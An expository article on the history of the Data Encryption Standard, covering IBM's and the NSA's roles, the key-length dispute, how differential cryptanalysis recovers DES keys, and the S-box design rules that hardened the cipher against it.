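# Differential Cryptanalysis and the Data Encryption Standard: When a Defence Reveals an Attack

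## The cipher, its makers and the two jobs of the NSA

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a method for encrypting computer data. A team at IBM designed it around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977 as the standard for protecting its unclassified data. The designers already knew of differential cryptanalysis, an attack that works against many ciphers of this kind, and they built DES to resist it. After talks with the US National Security Agency (NSA), IBM kept its design rules private because they would have revealed the attack, which did not appear in the open literature until 1990. Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, published the rules that May in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* and explained why IBM had kept them private. He writes as a participant and warns that he has strong opinions about DES and its history.

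### Keys and exhaustive search

A cipher turns readable text, the plaintext, into ciphertext using a key, a string of bits that the sender and receiver share and keep secret. A block cipher works through the text in pieces of a fixed size. DES takes 64 bits at a time, about eight typed characters, and turns them into 64 bits of ciphertext under a 56-bit key. The method is public. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by the agency that issued the cipher, records that the government required from the start that security depend only on the secrecy of the key, since it meant to publish everything else.

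An attacker who has one block of plaintext and the matching ciphertext can always try keys until one fits. *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (Meissner, 1976) describes a machine that encrypts the plaintext under some key and compares the result with the ciphertext. If the two differ, the machine adds one to the key and tries again. If they match, a second pair of blocks shows whether the match was chance. A thousand such machines that split the keys evenly finish in a thousandth of the time.

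Cryptographers call this exhaustive key search, or brute force, and the only protection against it is to have too many keys to try. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, about 72 quadrillion, and on average the search finds the right one halfway through. The government's test hardware of 1976 would have needed about 17,000 years to try them all. Exhaustive search is also the standard for judging every other attack, because by the usual definition a cipher of this type is good if nobody knows a faster way to read a message than trying the keys.

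### Inside DES

DES first shuffles the 64 bits into a fixed new order and cuts the block into a left half L and a right half R, of 32 bits each. Then it carries out the same operation sixteen times. Each pass, or round, makes new halves L′ and R′ out of the old ones:

L′ = R

R′ = L ⊕ f(R, K)

⊕ stands for "exclusive or" (XOR), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. K consists of 48 of the 56 key bits, selected differently in each round. After the last round, DES swaps the halves and reverses the opening shuffle.

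XORing with the same string twice restores the original, so a receiver with the key can recover the plaintext by running the same rounds with the key selections in reverse order. Coppersmith points out that this works for any function f. The resulting cipher could still be very weak, though, and the strength of DES depends largely on what its designers put inside f.

The function first expands the 32 bits of R to 48 by cutting them into eight groups of four and giving each group a copy of the neighbouring bit on either side. It XORs the result with the 48 key bits. Each of the eight six-bit groups then goes into its own S-box, a small fixed table that turns six bits into four. Finally, a fixed permutation, P, rearranges the 32 output bits so that the output of each S-box reaches several different S-boxes in the next round.

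The National Bureau of Standards' *Data Encryption Standard* (1977), the official text of the cipher, works through one lookup. Suppose the first S-box receives 011011. The two outer bits, 0 and 1, select row 1 of the table. The four middle bits, 1101, are 13 in binary, so they select column 13. The entry there is 5, so the S-box outputs 0101.

Everything in DES except the S-boxes is linear, meaning that it only moves bits or XORs them together. An attacker could break a cipher made entirely of such steps by solving simultaneous linear equations. Only the S-boxes prevent this, and their contents, 512 small numbers in eight tables, matter more than any other choice in the design. The official text describes the choice of the tables as "critical to the strength" of the encryption, but prints them without explaining any of the entries.

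### From cash machines to a federal standard

Work on DES began in the early 1970s, when a banking customer asked IBM for a way to encrypt the traffic between its cash machines and the central computer. Without encryption, a thief who tapped the line could record the message that authorises a payment and resend it until the machine was empty. IBM drew a team from two of its sites in New York State, Kingston and Yorktown Heights. Besides himself, the ten developers Coppersmith names include Horst Feistel, who had invented the family of ciphers to which DES belongs, and Walter Tuchman, the main designer of the final version.

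Separately, the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), the federal standards laboratory that later became NIST, started a project on computer security in 1972 and soon wanted one encryption method that every agency could use. Its first public call for candidates, in May 1973, produced nothing that met its criteria. A second call in August 1974 brought in IBM's algorithm. NBS published the full specification on 17 March 1975, invited comments, held two workshops in August and September 1976, and issued the standard, dated 15 January 1977. Banks also adopted it, and DES became the most widely used cipher in the world. NIST withdrew the last version, *FIPS Publication 46-3* (1999), in May 2005.

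NBS did not have the expertise to judge a cipher, and hardly anyone outside the NSA did either. According to a background paper for the September workshop, reprinted in *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977), the country had fewer than 50 cryptographic researchers outside the NSA, about 35 of them at universities. An informal search found four or five colleges that taught the subject. NBS therefore asked the NSA to evaluate the candidates.

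### One agency, two jobs

The NSA protects American communications and reads foreign ones. It calls the reading signals intelligence, or SIGINT. In the 1970s it called the protection communications security, or COMSEC, and today it uses the word cybersecurity. NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* still lists both as the agency's work.

David Boak, a senior official on the protecting side, described how the two halves of the NSA fit together in *COMSEC/SIGINT Relations* (Boak, 1979), written for the agency's internal journal. The NSA declassified the article in 2021. Boak wrote that the easiest way to describe COMSEC was to say that it "counters SIGINT". About 1,800 people at the NSA worked on COMSEC, and their job was to frustrate the SIGINT staff of hostile governments. The NSA's two sides competed for the same mathematicians, engineers and computer scientists, though not for linguists.

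The way to find out whether a cipher is safe is to try to break it, and a method that breaks one's own cipher may well break a foreign cipher of similar construction. The NSA's code makers can therefore learn from a new attack what to repair, while its code breakers learn what to try. Boak explains that his side set its standards partly by what the NSA's own code breakers could do, taking them as a model of a sufficiently good enemy. He also gives an example from the Vietnam War of eavesdropping that helped with protection. American listeners picked up North Vietnamese warnings of B-52 raids, sent well before the bombers arrived. The Pentagon then set up a staff to find out where the enemy was getting its information, and found that much of it came from insecure American communications.

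The arrangement causes little trouble inside a closed agency, because the code makers can use an attack without any foreign government hearing of it. But a strong cipher published as a standard protects any foreign ministry that copies it as well as American banks. This worried some people at the NSA. Bomgardner, in *Non-Secret Encryption*, quotes Robert Kibler, an agency mathematician, who feared in 1979 that growing public knowledge would erode the NSA's technical advantage and further hamper its SIGINT analysts. Boak was less worried, and expected the spread of cryptographic knowledge to make reading foreign traffic harder and more expensive, but not impossible.

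In the autumn of 1974 Whitfield Diffie, a cryptographer in the Stanford computer science circle, heard that an IBM cipher was about to become a national standard. As Diffie (1998) recalls in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, he reasoned that the NSA would not want a strong standard, because it feared being unable to read the messages, and could not safely endorse a weak one, because discovery would disgrace it. The agency did not in fact choose weak S-boxes, but Diffie had its incentives about right, and they explain why so many people later found the official reassurances hard to accept.

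### Defensive and offensive knowledge

Such a discovery can provide both defensive knowledge of how to make a system resist an attack or a failure and offensive knowledge of how to carry out the attack.

Suppose a safe maker discovers that a hammer blow at one spot on the door makes the bolt spring back. Knowing where to strike is offensive knowledge. The instruction "Weld a plate behind the door at this spot" is defensive knowledge, but any burglar who reads it learns where to strike. "Fit a second bolt of another make" also keeps the burglar out, perhaps at greater expense, without revealing anything about the blow. Only the second instruction is a separable finding, meaning a defensive finding that others can use without learning, or being able to reconstruct, the offensive knowledge behind it.

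Keeping quiet about the attack is not enough to meet the definition. If a maker sells doors with a plate already fitted and tells nobody, a burglar could still open one up, notice the plate and wonder what it is for. DES was published in much the same way. Its public tables contained the defence, but IBM and the NSA kept secret the rules that had produced them.

### The dispute over the 56-bit key

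The loudest public objection to DES concerned the number of possible keys, not hidden attacks. When the specification appeared in March 1975, Diffie thought the basic system might be sound but the number of keys rather small. He first estimated that a $650 million machine could break DES in a week. He took the idea to Martin Hellman of Stanford, and *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (Diffie and Hellman, 1977) lowered the estimate to $20 million and one day.

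Others put the cost much higher. Participants at the August 1976 workshop, which NBS called to study this machine, estimated several tens of millions of dollars for a one-day search and did not expect such a machine to run before 1990. At the September workshop, Tuchman of IBM guessed that it would cost ten times Hellman's figure and doubted that anyone would ever build one. Hellman answered that the cost of computation was falling tenfold every five years, so a key that was long enough now would later be too short. The mathematicians at that meeting concluded, over vigorous dissent, that 48 bits would have been too few, that 56 were acceptable, and that 64 would have been better but were not worth a delay. According to an NBS official, Motorola had warned that a chip 10 percent more complex would arrive about two years later, and users who wanted more security could run DES two or three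 times with different keys.

Hellman also told the meeting that the NSA had set the key size. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence held an inquiry, and its published report, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), partly supported this claim. It found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", but that IBM had made the decisions. Most of the scientists the committee consulted considered DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years. The critics thought this missed the point, because data can stay sensitive for longer than that and a widely used cipher is very hard to replace.

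Later events settled most of the dispute. In 1997 volunteers using computers across the internet found a DES key in five months. The next year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a special-purpose machine for about $130,000 that took four and a half days on average to find a key. NIST has since granted that the critics were right about the advance of electronics. Their cost estimates were less accurate. By Hellman's tenfold rule, a machine worth $20 million in 1976 should have cost under $1,000 by 1998, so either the starting price was too low or prices fell more slowly than he thought. The critics' conclusion still held, because many people who might want to read a bank's messages could afford $130,000.

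The same critics raised a second complaint at the same meetings, about the S-boxes. The S-boxes plainly had structure, IBM would not say what it was for, and some suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read DES messages. Anyone could assess the key length from the published standard by estimating what the chips for an exhaustive search would cost and when such a search would become practical. Outsiders could not assess the S-boxes in that way without knowing what the designers had been guarding against. A longer key would not have allayed the suspicion about the S-boxes, nor would publishing the design rules have slowed an exhaustive search.

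## How differential cryptanalysis recovers a key

The designers of DES had been guarding against differential cryptanalysis. In this attack, someone encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and uses the likely differences between the results to find the key. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir applied the attack to DES and named it in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990). They were then at the Weizmann Institute in Israel and had no access to IBM's work.

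The attacker knows the published design and can also choose messages and get them encrypted under the victim's key, for instance by passing them through a machine that holds the key. Cryptographers call such messages chosen plaintext.

### Comparing two encryptions

An attacker cannot follow a single message through DES. As Coppersmith explains, the cipher XORs unknown key bits into the message before every S-box, so the attacker cannot tell which S-box entries the cipher uses.

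Following two messages at once gets around this. Suppose that at some S-box the six message bits are a in one encryption and b in the other. Both encryptions use the same six key bits, k, so the S-box receives a ⊕ k the first time and b ⊕ k the second. The attacker knows neither value, but the difference between them does not depend on the key:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The two copies of k cancel, because any string XORed with itself gives zeros. "Difference" here always means the XOR of two strings. If a is 000001 and b is 110101, the two inputs to the S-box differ by 110100 under every key.

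The other linear steps are just as predictable. The expansion and the permutation P only copy or move bits, so they copy or move the differences in the same way. When DES XORs the output of f into the left half, the differences are XORed too. The initial permutation is public, so an attacker can choose messages that give any desired output from it, and the rest of this account starts after it.

### The difference table of an S-box

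The S-boxes are less predictable. Identical inputs always give identical outputs, but when two inputs differ, the output difference depends on their actual values, which depend on the key. Still, a given input difference produces some output differences much more often than others.

For the first S-box, S1, the 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs with the input difference 110100. Anyone with the published table can look up both outputs for each pair and XOR them to get the output difference. Coppersmith points out that only eight of the 16 possible output differences occur, and that one of them, 0010, comes from eight of the 32 pairs. If S1 spread the results evenly, each output difference would come from two pairs.

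| Output difference | 0001 | 0010 | 0011 | 0100 | 0111 | 1000 | 1101 | 1111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs out of 32 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

These figures make up one row of the difference table of S1. The table has a row for each of the 64 input differences and a column for each of the 16 output differences. Biham and Shamir count every pair in both orders, so their entries are twice as large, but the proportions are the same. Between a fifth and a third of the entries in the eight S-box tables are zero. The largest entry for any nonzero input difference is eight pairs out of 32, a limit the designers set on purpose.

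An attacker who knows only that two inputs to S1 differ by 110100 can therefore predict an output difference of 0010 and be right a quarter of the time, compared with one time in sixteen for a blind guess.

### Recovering six key bits

The difference table also lets the attacker work backwards. If they know the message bits that reached an S-box in both encryptions, and the difference between the two outputs, they can rule out most of the possible values of the six key bits.

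In an example from Biham and Shamir, the message bits at S1 are 000001 and 110101, and the outputs differ by 1101. Only four of the 32 pairs with input difference 110100 produce that output difference. S1 must have received one of those four pairs, in either order, so its first input has eight possible values. XORing each of them with the message bits 000001 gives a possible key value, so this one pair of messages reduces the 64 possible key values to eight.

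The true value in the example is 100011. With it, the S-box receives 100010 and 010110. The published table turns these into 0001 and 1100, which do differ by 1101.

A second pair of messages gives another list of possible values, and the true one must be on both. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, a book-length account of the attack, work through such a pair:

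| Message bits at S1 | Output difference | Key values that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 000001 and 110101 | 1101 | 000111, 010001, **010111**, 011101, **100011**, 100101, 101001, 110011 |
| 100001 and 010101 | 0011 | 000000, 010100, **010111**, 100000, **100011**, 110100 |

Only 010111 and 100011 appear in both rows. They differ by 110100, the same difference as the message bits, so replacing one key value with the other swaps the two inputs to the S-box. No other pair with this difference can distinguish the two key values, but a pair with another difference can. For example, if the message bits are 000001 and 000000, the outputs differ by 1101 under the true key value and by 0111 under the other.

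### Predicting the differences inside the cipher

The example assumed that the attacker knows what reached the S-box and how its outputs differed. In the last round, the attacker can read the input to f from the ciphertext, because that half of the block passes through unchanged. They can't read the output of f directly, because DES XORs it with the other half, whose value before the round is hidden. But they can work out the output difference if they know how the two messages differed in that half before the round.

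With only three rounds, the attacker can know this for certain. In the conference version of *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir (1991) choose two messages whose right halves are identical. In round 1, f then gives the same output for both, so the difference between the left halves is unchanged. Round 2 moves this difference into the half that round 3 will XOR with the output of f. The attacker XORs it with the difference in the ciphertexts to get the output difference of f in round 3. They can then narrow down the key at all eight S-boxes, as in the example, and the true key fits every pair.

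In a longer cipher, the difference has to pass through S-boxes, and the attacker can only predict it with some probability. A characteristic is a predicted round-by-round pattern of differences, together with the probability that a pair of messages follows it. An S-box is active in a round if its inputs differ between the two messages. The outputs of an inactive S-box never differ, so the probability of a characteristic is the product of the difference-table probabilities for the active ones. This treats the S-boxes as independent. Coppersmith notes that they are not, but that the simplification does not materially affect the result.

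One characteristic covers three rounds with a probability of 1/16:

1. The right halves differ in a single bit, which enters only S2. In a quarter of cases the outputs of S2 differ by 1010, and P moves the two differing bits to known positions. The attacker has chosen left halves that differ in exactly those positions, so the XOR cancels the difference. The one-bit difference moves to the left half.
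2. The right halves are now identical, so no S-box is active and the prediction cannot fail. The one-bit difference moves back to the right half.
3. The single bit enters S2 again, and again the outputs differ by 1010 in a quarter of cases.

Biham and Shamir were able to use this characteristic against a six-round version of DES because the attacker does not have to predict the last three rounds in full. If the pair has followed the pattern, the right halves differ in only two bits after round 3. Five of the eight S-boxes in round 4 then receive the same input for both messages, so 20 of the 32 output bits of f are also the same. The half of the block that carries these bits passes through round 5 unchanged, and round 6 XORs it with the output of f. The attacker can then calculate the output differences of five S-boxes in the last round, which involve 30 key bits. A second characteristic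 of the same kind brings the total to 42 bits, and the attacker finds the other 14 by trying all 16,384 combinations. The attack needed 240 ciphertexts and took about 0.3 seconds on a personal computer.

### Counting the suggested keys

A characteristic with a probability of 1/16 fails for fifteen pairs out of sixteen. Biham and Shamir call a pair that follows the whole pattern a right pair and any other a wrong pair. The attacker cannot look inside the cipher to see which is which. For a wrong pair, the attacker usually calculates a false output difference, and the key values that fit it are more or less random. The true key may not be among them, so keeping only the values that fit every pair no longer works.

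The attacker instead keeps a tally for each possible value of the key bits and adds one whenever a pair suggests that value. Every right pair adds one to the true value's tally, while the wrong pairs spread their counts over all the values.

Biham (2014), in the lecture slides *Differential Cryptanalysis*, gives the figures for DES reduced to eight rounds. The attack uses a five-round characteristic with a probability of about 1/10,486 to find 30 key bits at five S-boxes. Every right pair suggests the true value of those bits, so the true value comes up about once in 10,486 pairs. An average pair suggests four values at each S-box, which makes 4^5, or 1,024, combinations out of about a billion, so only about one pair in a million suggests any particular wrong value. Among 100,000 pairs, the true value should come up about ten times, 100 times as often as any particular wrong value, and most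 wrong values should not come up at all.

Biham and Shamir call this factor of 100 the signal-to-noise ratio, and it determines how much text the attacker needs. In their experiments, 20 to 40 right pairs were enough when the ratio was between 1 and 2, and three or four were enough when it was much higher.

A billion tallies were too many for a personal computer in 1990, so Biham and Shamir counted only 18 key bits at a time, which needed about 262,000 tallies. They used the other S-boxes to throw out pairs whose differences were impossible according to the tables. This lowered the ratio to about 1.2. With 150,000 pairs, a wrong value was expected to be counted about 24 times and the true one about 53 times. The program found the whole key in under two minutes in 95 percent of trials, and almost every time with 250,000 pairs. A version with more memory needed only 25,000 pairs.

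### A pattern that repeats every two rounds

The eight-round attack does not extend directly to sixteen rounds. Biham puts the probabilities of the best characteristics at 1/16 for three rounds, about 1/800 for four, 1/10,000 for five and 1/1,000,000 for six. The probabilities fall increasingly fast because each differing bit tends to activate more S-boxes in the next round. At this rate, a characteristic of nine or ten rounds would have a probability below 2^-56, and finding a single right pair would take longer than trying every key.

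Biham and Shamir avoided this with a difference that returns to its original form every two rounds. The two messages start with identical right halves, and their left halves differ in five particular bits. Biham and Shamir call this left-half difference ψ, which is 19600000 in hexadecimal.

In the first of the two rounds, the inputs to f are identical, so its outputs are too. No S-box is active, and the prediction always holds. The swap of halves then moves ψ to the right half.

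In the second round, ψ enters f and activates the neighbouring S-boxes S1, S2 and S3. The pattern continues only if each of them gives the same output for both messages despite different inputs. If so, f adds no new difference, and the swap returns ψ to the left and leaves the right halves identical. The difference is now the same as at the start, so the next two rounds can repeat the pattern.

For the input differences that ψ produces, the outputs agree in 7 of the 32 pairs at S1, 4 of 32 at S2 and 5 of 32 at S3. The probability that all three agree is

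7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 1/234.

Over a few rounds, this pattern is less probable than the best alternatives. Five rounds of it have a probability of about 1/55,000, compared with 1/10,486 for the characteristic in the eight-round attack. But every two rounds lower the probability by the same factor of 234, however long the cipher, and from seven rounds onwards Biham and Shamir knew of nothing better. They found their characteristics by hand and with a search program, and had no proof that better ones did not exist. The designers' rules made the pattern this improbable, since in DES two different inputs to f can give the same output only if at least three neighbouring S-boxes are active.

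Thirteen rounds that begin and end with an inactive round contain six active ones. A pair follows the pattern through all thirteen rounds with probability (35/8192)^6, or about 2^-47.2. The attacker therefore has to try roughly 2^47 pairs, about 160 trillion, to expect one right pair.

In their 1990 paper, Biham and Shamir used these thirteen rounds to attack a fifteen-round version of DES with about 2^52 encryptions, fewer than the 2^56 needed to try every key. Against the full sixteen-round cipher, they needed a seventh active round, which lowered the probability to about 2^-55. The attack then took 2^58 encryptions, which made it slower than trying every key.

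### The full sixteen rounds

In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES*, Biham and Shamir (1993) added a sixteenth round without lowering the probability by putting it at the beginning and starting the repeating pattern in round 2.

For this to work, the two messages must leave round 1 with left halves that differ by ψ and identical right halves. The attacker can easily arrange the left halves by choosing plaintexts whose right halves differ by ψ, since the right half becomes the left. Making the right halves identical is harder, because the left halves of the plaintexts must differ by exactly the output difference of f in round 1, so that the XOR cancels it, and the attacker does not know that difference. However, ψ activates only S1, S2 and S3, which together output 12 bits, so the difference can take at most 2^12, or 4,096, values.

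The attacker covers every possible output difference of f in one batch. They encrypt 4,096 messages that run through every setting of those 12 bits in the left half, and then another 4,096 that do the same with ψ XORed into the right half. Each message in one group forms a pair with each message in the other, so 8,192 encryptions yield nearly 17 million pairs. Exactly 4,096 of these pairs cancel the output difference, whatever it was. A batch therefore contains a right pair with probability about 2^12 × 2^-47.2, or 2^-35.2.

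Checking 17 million pairs one at a time would take more work than the batch saves. But in a right pair, the two ciphertexts must match in 20 particular bits, so the attacker sorts the ciphertexts by those bits and looks for repeats. About 16 pairs pass this test by chance, and further checks against the difference tables leave between one and two.

This version of the attack also doesn't need the tallies. The attacker derives a short list of complete 56-bit keys from each surviving pair and tries them immediately. A single right pair reveals the key, and 2^35 batches give a better than even chance of finding one.

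Those batches contain 2^48 messages. A second repeating pattern with the same probability lets the attacker form more pairs from the same messages, which reduces the number needed to 2^47. The attacker can discard more than 99.9 percent of the ciphertexts as soon as they arrive. Analysing the remaining 2^36 takes about as long as 2^37 encryptions. Exhaustive search takes up to 2^55 encryptions, because a symmetry in DES lets an attacker with suitable text test two keys at once. The differential attack was the first published attack on the full cipher to beat exhaustive search by more than the factor of two that this symmetry provides.

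According to the figures in Biham and Shamir's book, the amount of text the attack needs grows quickly with the number of rounds. Known plaintext is text that the attacker has along with its ciphertext but did not choose.

| Rounds | Chosen plaintexts | Known plaintexts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2^3 | 2^33 |
| 6 | 2^8 | 2^36 |
| 8 | 2^14 | 2^38 |
| 10 | 2^24 | 2^43 |
| 12 | 2^31 | 2^47 |
| 14 | 2^39 | 2^51 |
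| 16 | 2^47 | 2^55 |

The attack works with known plaintext because a large enough random collection contains pairs with any given difference. But breaking all sixteen rounds this way would take 2^55 messages, so the method would save nothing over exhaustive search.

### Impractical against DES, dangerous elsewhere

By these counts, the attack on the full cipher appears to take hundreds of times less work than trying every key. Coppersmith argues that this comparison is misleading and that the attack was infeasible. Attackers can run the 2^56 trials of an exhaustive search on their own machines, and can buy more of them, but the 2^47 chosen messages have to be encrypted by a machine that holds the victim's key. The messages come to more than 1.2 × 10^15 bytes, which would take the victim's machine about 38 years at a million bytes a second, even if it did nothing else.

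Biham and Shamir saw more of a threat to banks. Their attack still works if the bank changes its key frequently, because each pair of messages is analysed separately and a right pair reveals whichever key was in use at the time. An attacker who finds the key before the next change could forge a large transfer. The attacker also does not need to collect the full amount of text, since 2^40 messages give about a 1 percent chance of success. But even 2^40 messages are nearly nine trillion bytes of text that the attacker has to choose and the bank has to encrypt, so Coppersmith's argument is stronger. Exhaustive search, which eventually broke DES in practice, needs only a block or two of plaintext with its matching ciphertext.

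The attack needs an enormous amount of text against DES, but ciphers of similar construction could be far weaker. Biham and Shamir showed this by changing only the S-boxes. If the designers had filled the S-boxes at random, almost every one would have given the same output for some pair of inputs that differ only in the two middle bits. The neighbouring S-boxes do not receive those bits, so a repeating pattern would need only one active S-box, whereas DES requires three. In 97 percent of random sets of eight S-boxes, such a pattern has a probability of at least 1/8, compared with 1/234 in DES. An attacker could then break all sixteen rounds with about a million pairs of messages.

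Much smaller changes also weaken the cipher. If the third number in the first row of S1 were the same as the first, a single active S-box could again carry a repeating pattern, this time with a probability of 1/32. With that change to just one of the 512 numbers in the tables, the attack would need only about 2^37 pairs of texts.

A cipher designer who did not know about the attack had no reason to calculate difference tables, and random-looking S-boxes would have seemed sensible. Biham and Shamir later used the attack to break several published ciphers, including the Japanese cipher FEAL, whose designers had described it as better than DES in several respects.

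## How the designers hardened DES against the attack

The IBM team, which called differential cryptanalysis the "T attack", weakened it in two ways. The probability of a characteristic is the product of one factor for each active S-box, so the designers made the factors small and the active S-boxes numerous. Coppersmith lists eight rules for the S-boxes and three for the permutation P, and adds that the team's other rules concerned only ease of implementation.

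### The rules for the S-boxes and the permutation

Several of the rules depend on where a bit enters an S-box. The S-boxes form a ring, with S8 next to S1. Each S-box shares the two leftmost of its six input bits with the neighbour on its left, and the two rightmost with the neighbour on its right. Coppersmith calls these four the end bits. No other S-box receives the two middle bits.

| Rule | Requirement | Effect |
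|---|---|---|
| S-1 | Each S-box takes in six bits and puts out four. | Fits the cipher on one chip |
| S-2 | No single output bit is close to an XOR of input bits. | Keeps the cipher from being nearly linear |
| S-3 | While the first and last input bits stay fixed, the 16 settings of the other four give 16 different outputs. | A difference that reaches only one S-box cannot vanish there |
| S-4 | Inputs that differ in one bit give outputs that differ in at least two. | One active S-box activates others |
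| S-5 | Inputs that differ in exactly the two private bits give outputs that differ in at least two. | Same as S-4 |
| S-6 | Inputs that differ in the first two bits and agree in the last two never give the same output. | A difference that reaches only two neighbouring S-boxes cannot vanish in both |
| S-7 | For any nonzero input difference, at most 8 of the 32 pairs give the same output difference. | The attacker's prediction holds at most a quarter of the time at each active S-box |
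| S-8 | The chance that a difference vanishes in three neighbouring S-boxes is as small as possible. | Makes the best repeating pattern less probable |
| P-1 | Two of an S-box's output bits go to private bits in the next round, and two go to end bits. | Half of the output bits activate two S-boxes each |
| P-2 | The four output bits reach six different S-boxes, and no two reach the same one. | Two differing bits always activate at least two S-boxes |
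| P-3 | If an output bit of one S-box goes to a private bit of another, no output bit of the second goes to a private bit of the first. | Rules out patterns with one active S-box in every round |

The designers adopted the first two rules for reasons other than differential cryptanalysis. S-1 limited each S-box to six input bits and four output bits because that was the largest size that let all of DES fit on a single chip in 1974. S-2 was necessary because the S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of the cipher.

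The published tables illustrate the other rules. S1 turns 000000 into 1110 and 000100 into 1101. The inputs differ in one private bit, and the outputs differ in two bits, as S-4 requires. Changing the second output to 1110 would break both S-3 and S-4. Biham and Shamir showed that this one-number change makes possible a repeating pattern with only one active S-box.

### Why one active S-box leads to others

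In each round, DES XORs the output of f into the half of the block that was the input to f one round earlier. The result becomes the input to f one round later. So wherever the outputs of f differ between the two messages, the inputs to f must differ at the same position in either the round before or the round after, which makes at least one S-box active there. At least one of any two consecutive rounds must also have an active S-box, because otherwise the two messages would be identical.

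Suppose a round has exactly one active S-box. Its neighbours are inactive, so the end bits it shares with them do not differ, and the whole input difference lies in its two private bits. At least two output bits must then differ, by S-4 if one private bit differs and by S-5 if both do. By P-2, these output bits go to different S-boxes, so the rounds before and after must together contain at least two active S-boxes.

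P-3 rules out a pattern that this still seems to allow, with one active S-box in every round, where one of the two differing bits belongs to the round before and the other to the round after. In that pattern, each bit could activate only one S-box, so it would have to arrive at a private bit. The S-box in this round would then send an output bit to a private bit of the S-box in the previous round, and that S-box would send one back in the same way, which P-3 forbids.

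When two neighbouring S-boxes are active, the attacker wants both to give the same output for the two messages, so that the difference stops there. The first two input bits of the left S-box do not differ, because its other neighbour is inactive. If its last bit did not differ either, S-3 would make the outputs differ, so the last bit must differ. The same reasoning from the other side shows that the first bit of the right S-box must differ. The two S-boxes share these bits, so the right one's input difference begins with 11 and ends with 00. S-6 guarantees that its outputs then differ in at least one bit, which activates an S-box in the round before or after.

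From these and similar arguments, Coppersmith concludes that every pattern has an average of at least 1.6 active S-boxes per round, with one exception involving three neighbouring S-boxes. Sixteen rounds then contain at least 25.6 on average, and S-7 limits each to a factor of 1/4, so the probability of the pattern is at most

(1/4)^25.6 = 2^-51.2.

This calculation treats the S-boxes as independent. The margin is also smaller than it looks, because an attacker does not have to predict all sixteen rounds. For the thirteen rounds that Biham and Shamir's final attack relies on, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 2^-41.6 on the probability, which would be better for the attacker than the 2^-47.2 they had.

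However, a pattern could reach that limit only with the full probability of 1/4 at every active S-box, and the counting argument does not show that such a pattern exists. A computer search later settled the question. *25 Years of Linear Cryptanalysis*, a retrospective talk by Matsui (2018), describes an algorithm that finds the most probable pattern by extending partial patterns round by round and dropping any that can no longer beat the best one found so far. Over fifteen rounds of DES, the most probable pattern is the repeating one that Biham and Shamir had already found, with a probability of 2^-55.1. Every pattern covered by the 1.6 average is less probable than that, although the average alone would have allowed a probability of 2^-48.

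### Three neighbouring S-boxes

The repeating pattern falls under the exception because it has three neighbouring active S-boxes in every second round, an average of only 1.5 per round. The permutation P cannot help because the outputs of f never differ, so P has no difference to move. Coppersmith calls this the most difficult case for the designers.

Their other rules did leave the attacker little choice of input difference. Write 1 for a bit that differs and 0 for a bit that does not:

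1. The left S-box begins with 00, because its outer neighbour is inactive. Since its outputs agree, S-3 requires it to end with a 1.
2. The right S-box ends with 00 for the same reason, and must begin with a 1.
3. The second bit of the right S-box must be 0, since S-6 would otherwise make its outputs differ. This is also the last bit of the middle S-box.
4. The middle S-box now ends with a 0, so S-3 requires it to begin with a 1.

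Together with the shared bits, this fixes everything except the private bits:

| S-box | Input difference |
|---|---|
| Left | 00cd11 |
| Middle | 11gh10 |
| Right | 10km00 |

The attacker can choose the six lettered bits, which gives four options at each S-box, and can choose which three neighbours to use. To calculate the attacker's best result in advance, the designers took the most favourable option at each of the three S-boxes, for each of the eight positions around the ring, and multiplied the probabilities. Under S-8, they had to make the largest of the eight products as small as they could. In the finished cipher, the largest product is 35/8192, or about 1/234, for S1, S2 and S3. Biham and Shamir later exploited it.

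Coppersmith does not calculate how much S-8 added to the general limit in S-7, but it follows from his figures. With S-7 alone, each of the three S-boxes could have contributed 1/4, which makes

(1/4)^3 = 1/64

for every two rounds. The attack needs six repetitions, so the probability could have been as high as 2^-36. With the 1/234 that the designers achieved, it is about 2^-47. The attacker therefore needs some 2,400 times more data. Without S-8, the 38 years that a victim's machine would spend encrypting the text could have been about six days. Most of the practical safety margin against this pattern may thus have come from the least obvious rule on the list, one that a designer could hardly have written without having tried the attack.

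Matsui compared all 40,320 orders of the eight S-boxes and found some in which the best pattern has a probability of 1/256 for every two rounds, which is lower than the designers achieved. Strictly speaking, then, DES does not satisfy S-8 as Coppersmith words it. But over fifteen rounds the probabilities differ by only a factor of less than two, and by Matsui's counts fewer than 3 percent of the orders do better than the original.

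New S-boxes can do better still. *DES S-box Generator*, by De Meyer and Vaudenay, describes a program that takes about a minute to produce a complete set satisfying Coppersmith's rules. It first builds rows, each a rearrangement of the numbers 0 to 15, and then looks for rows that can form an S-box without breaking a rule. With one of their sets, according to Matsui, the best fifteen-round pattern has a probability of 2^-61.8, about a hundred times lower than in DES. The IBM team had good rules but, with the computers of 1974, did not find the best tables that satisfy them.

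### What happens when the tables change

Before the rules were public, Biham and Shamir investigated them by altering DES and measuring how much weaker it became. Each alteration can now be matched to the rules it breaks. The figures below come from the refined version of their attack, so some are lower than the ones they first obtained.

| Change to DES | Main rules broken | Chosen plaintexts needed |
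|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2^47 |
| Fill each row of the S-boxes with a random rearrangement of 0 to 15 | S-4 to S-8 | 2^44 to 2^48 |
| Put S1, S7 and S4 next to each other | S-8 | 2^38 |
| Change one number in one S-box | S-3, S-4 | 2^33 |
| Use S-boxes with uniform difference tables | S-3 | 2^26 |
| Fill the S-boxes at random | S-3 to S-8 | 2^21 |
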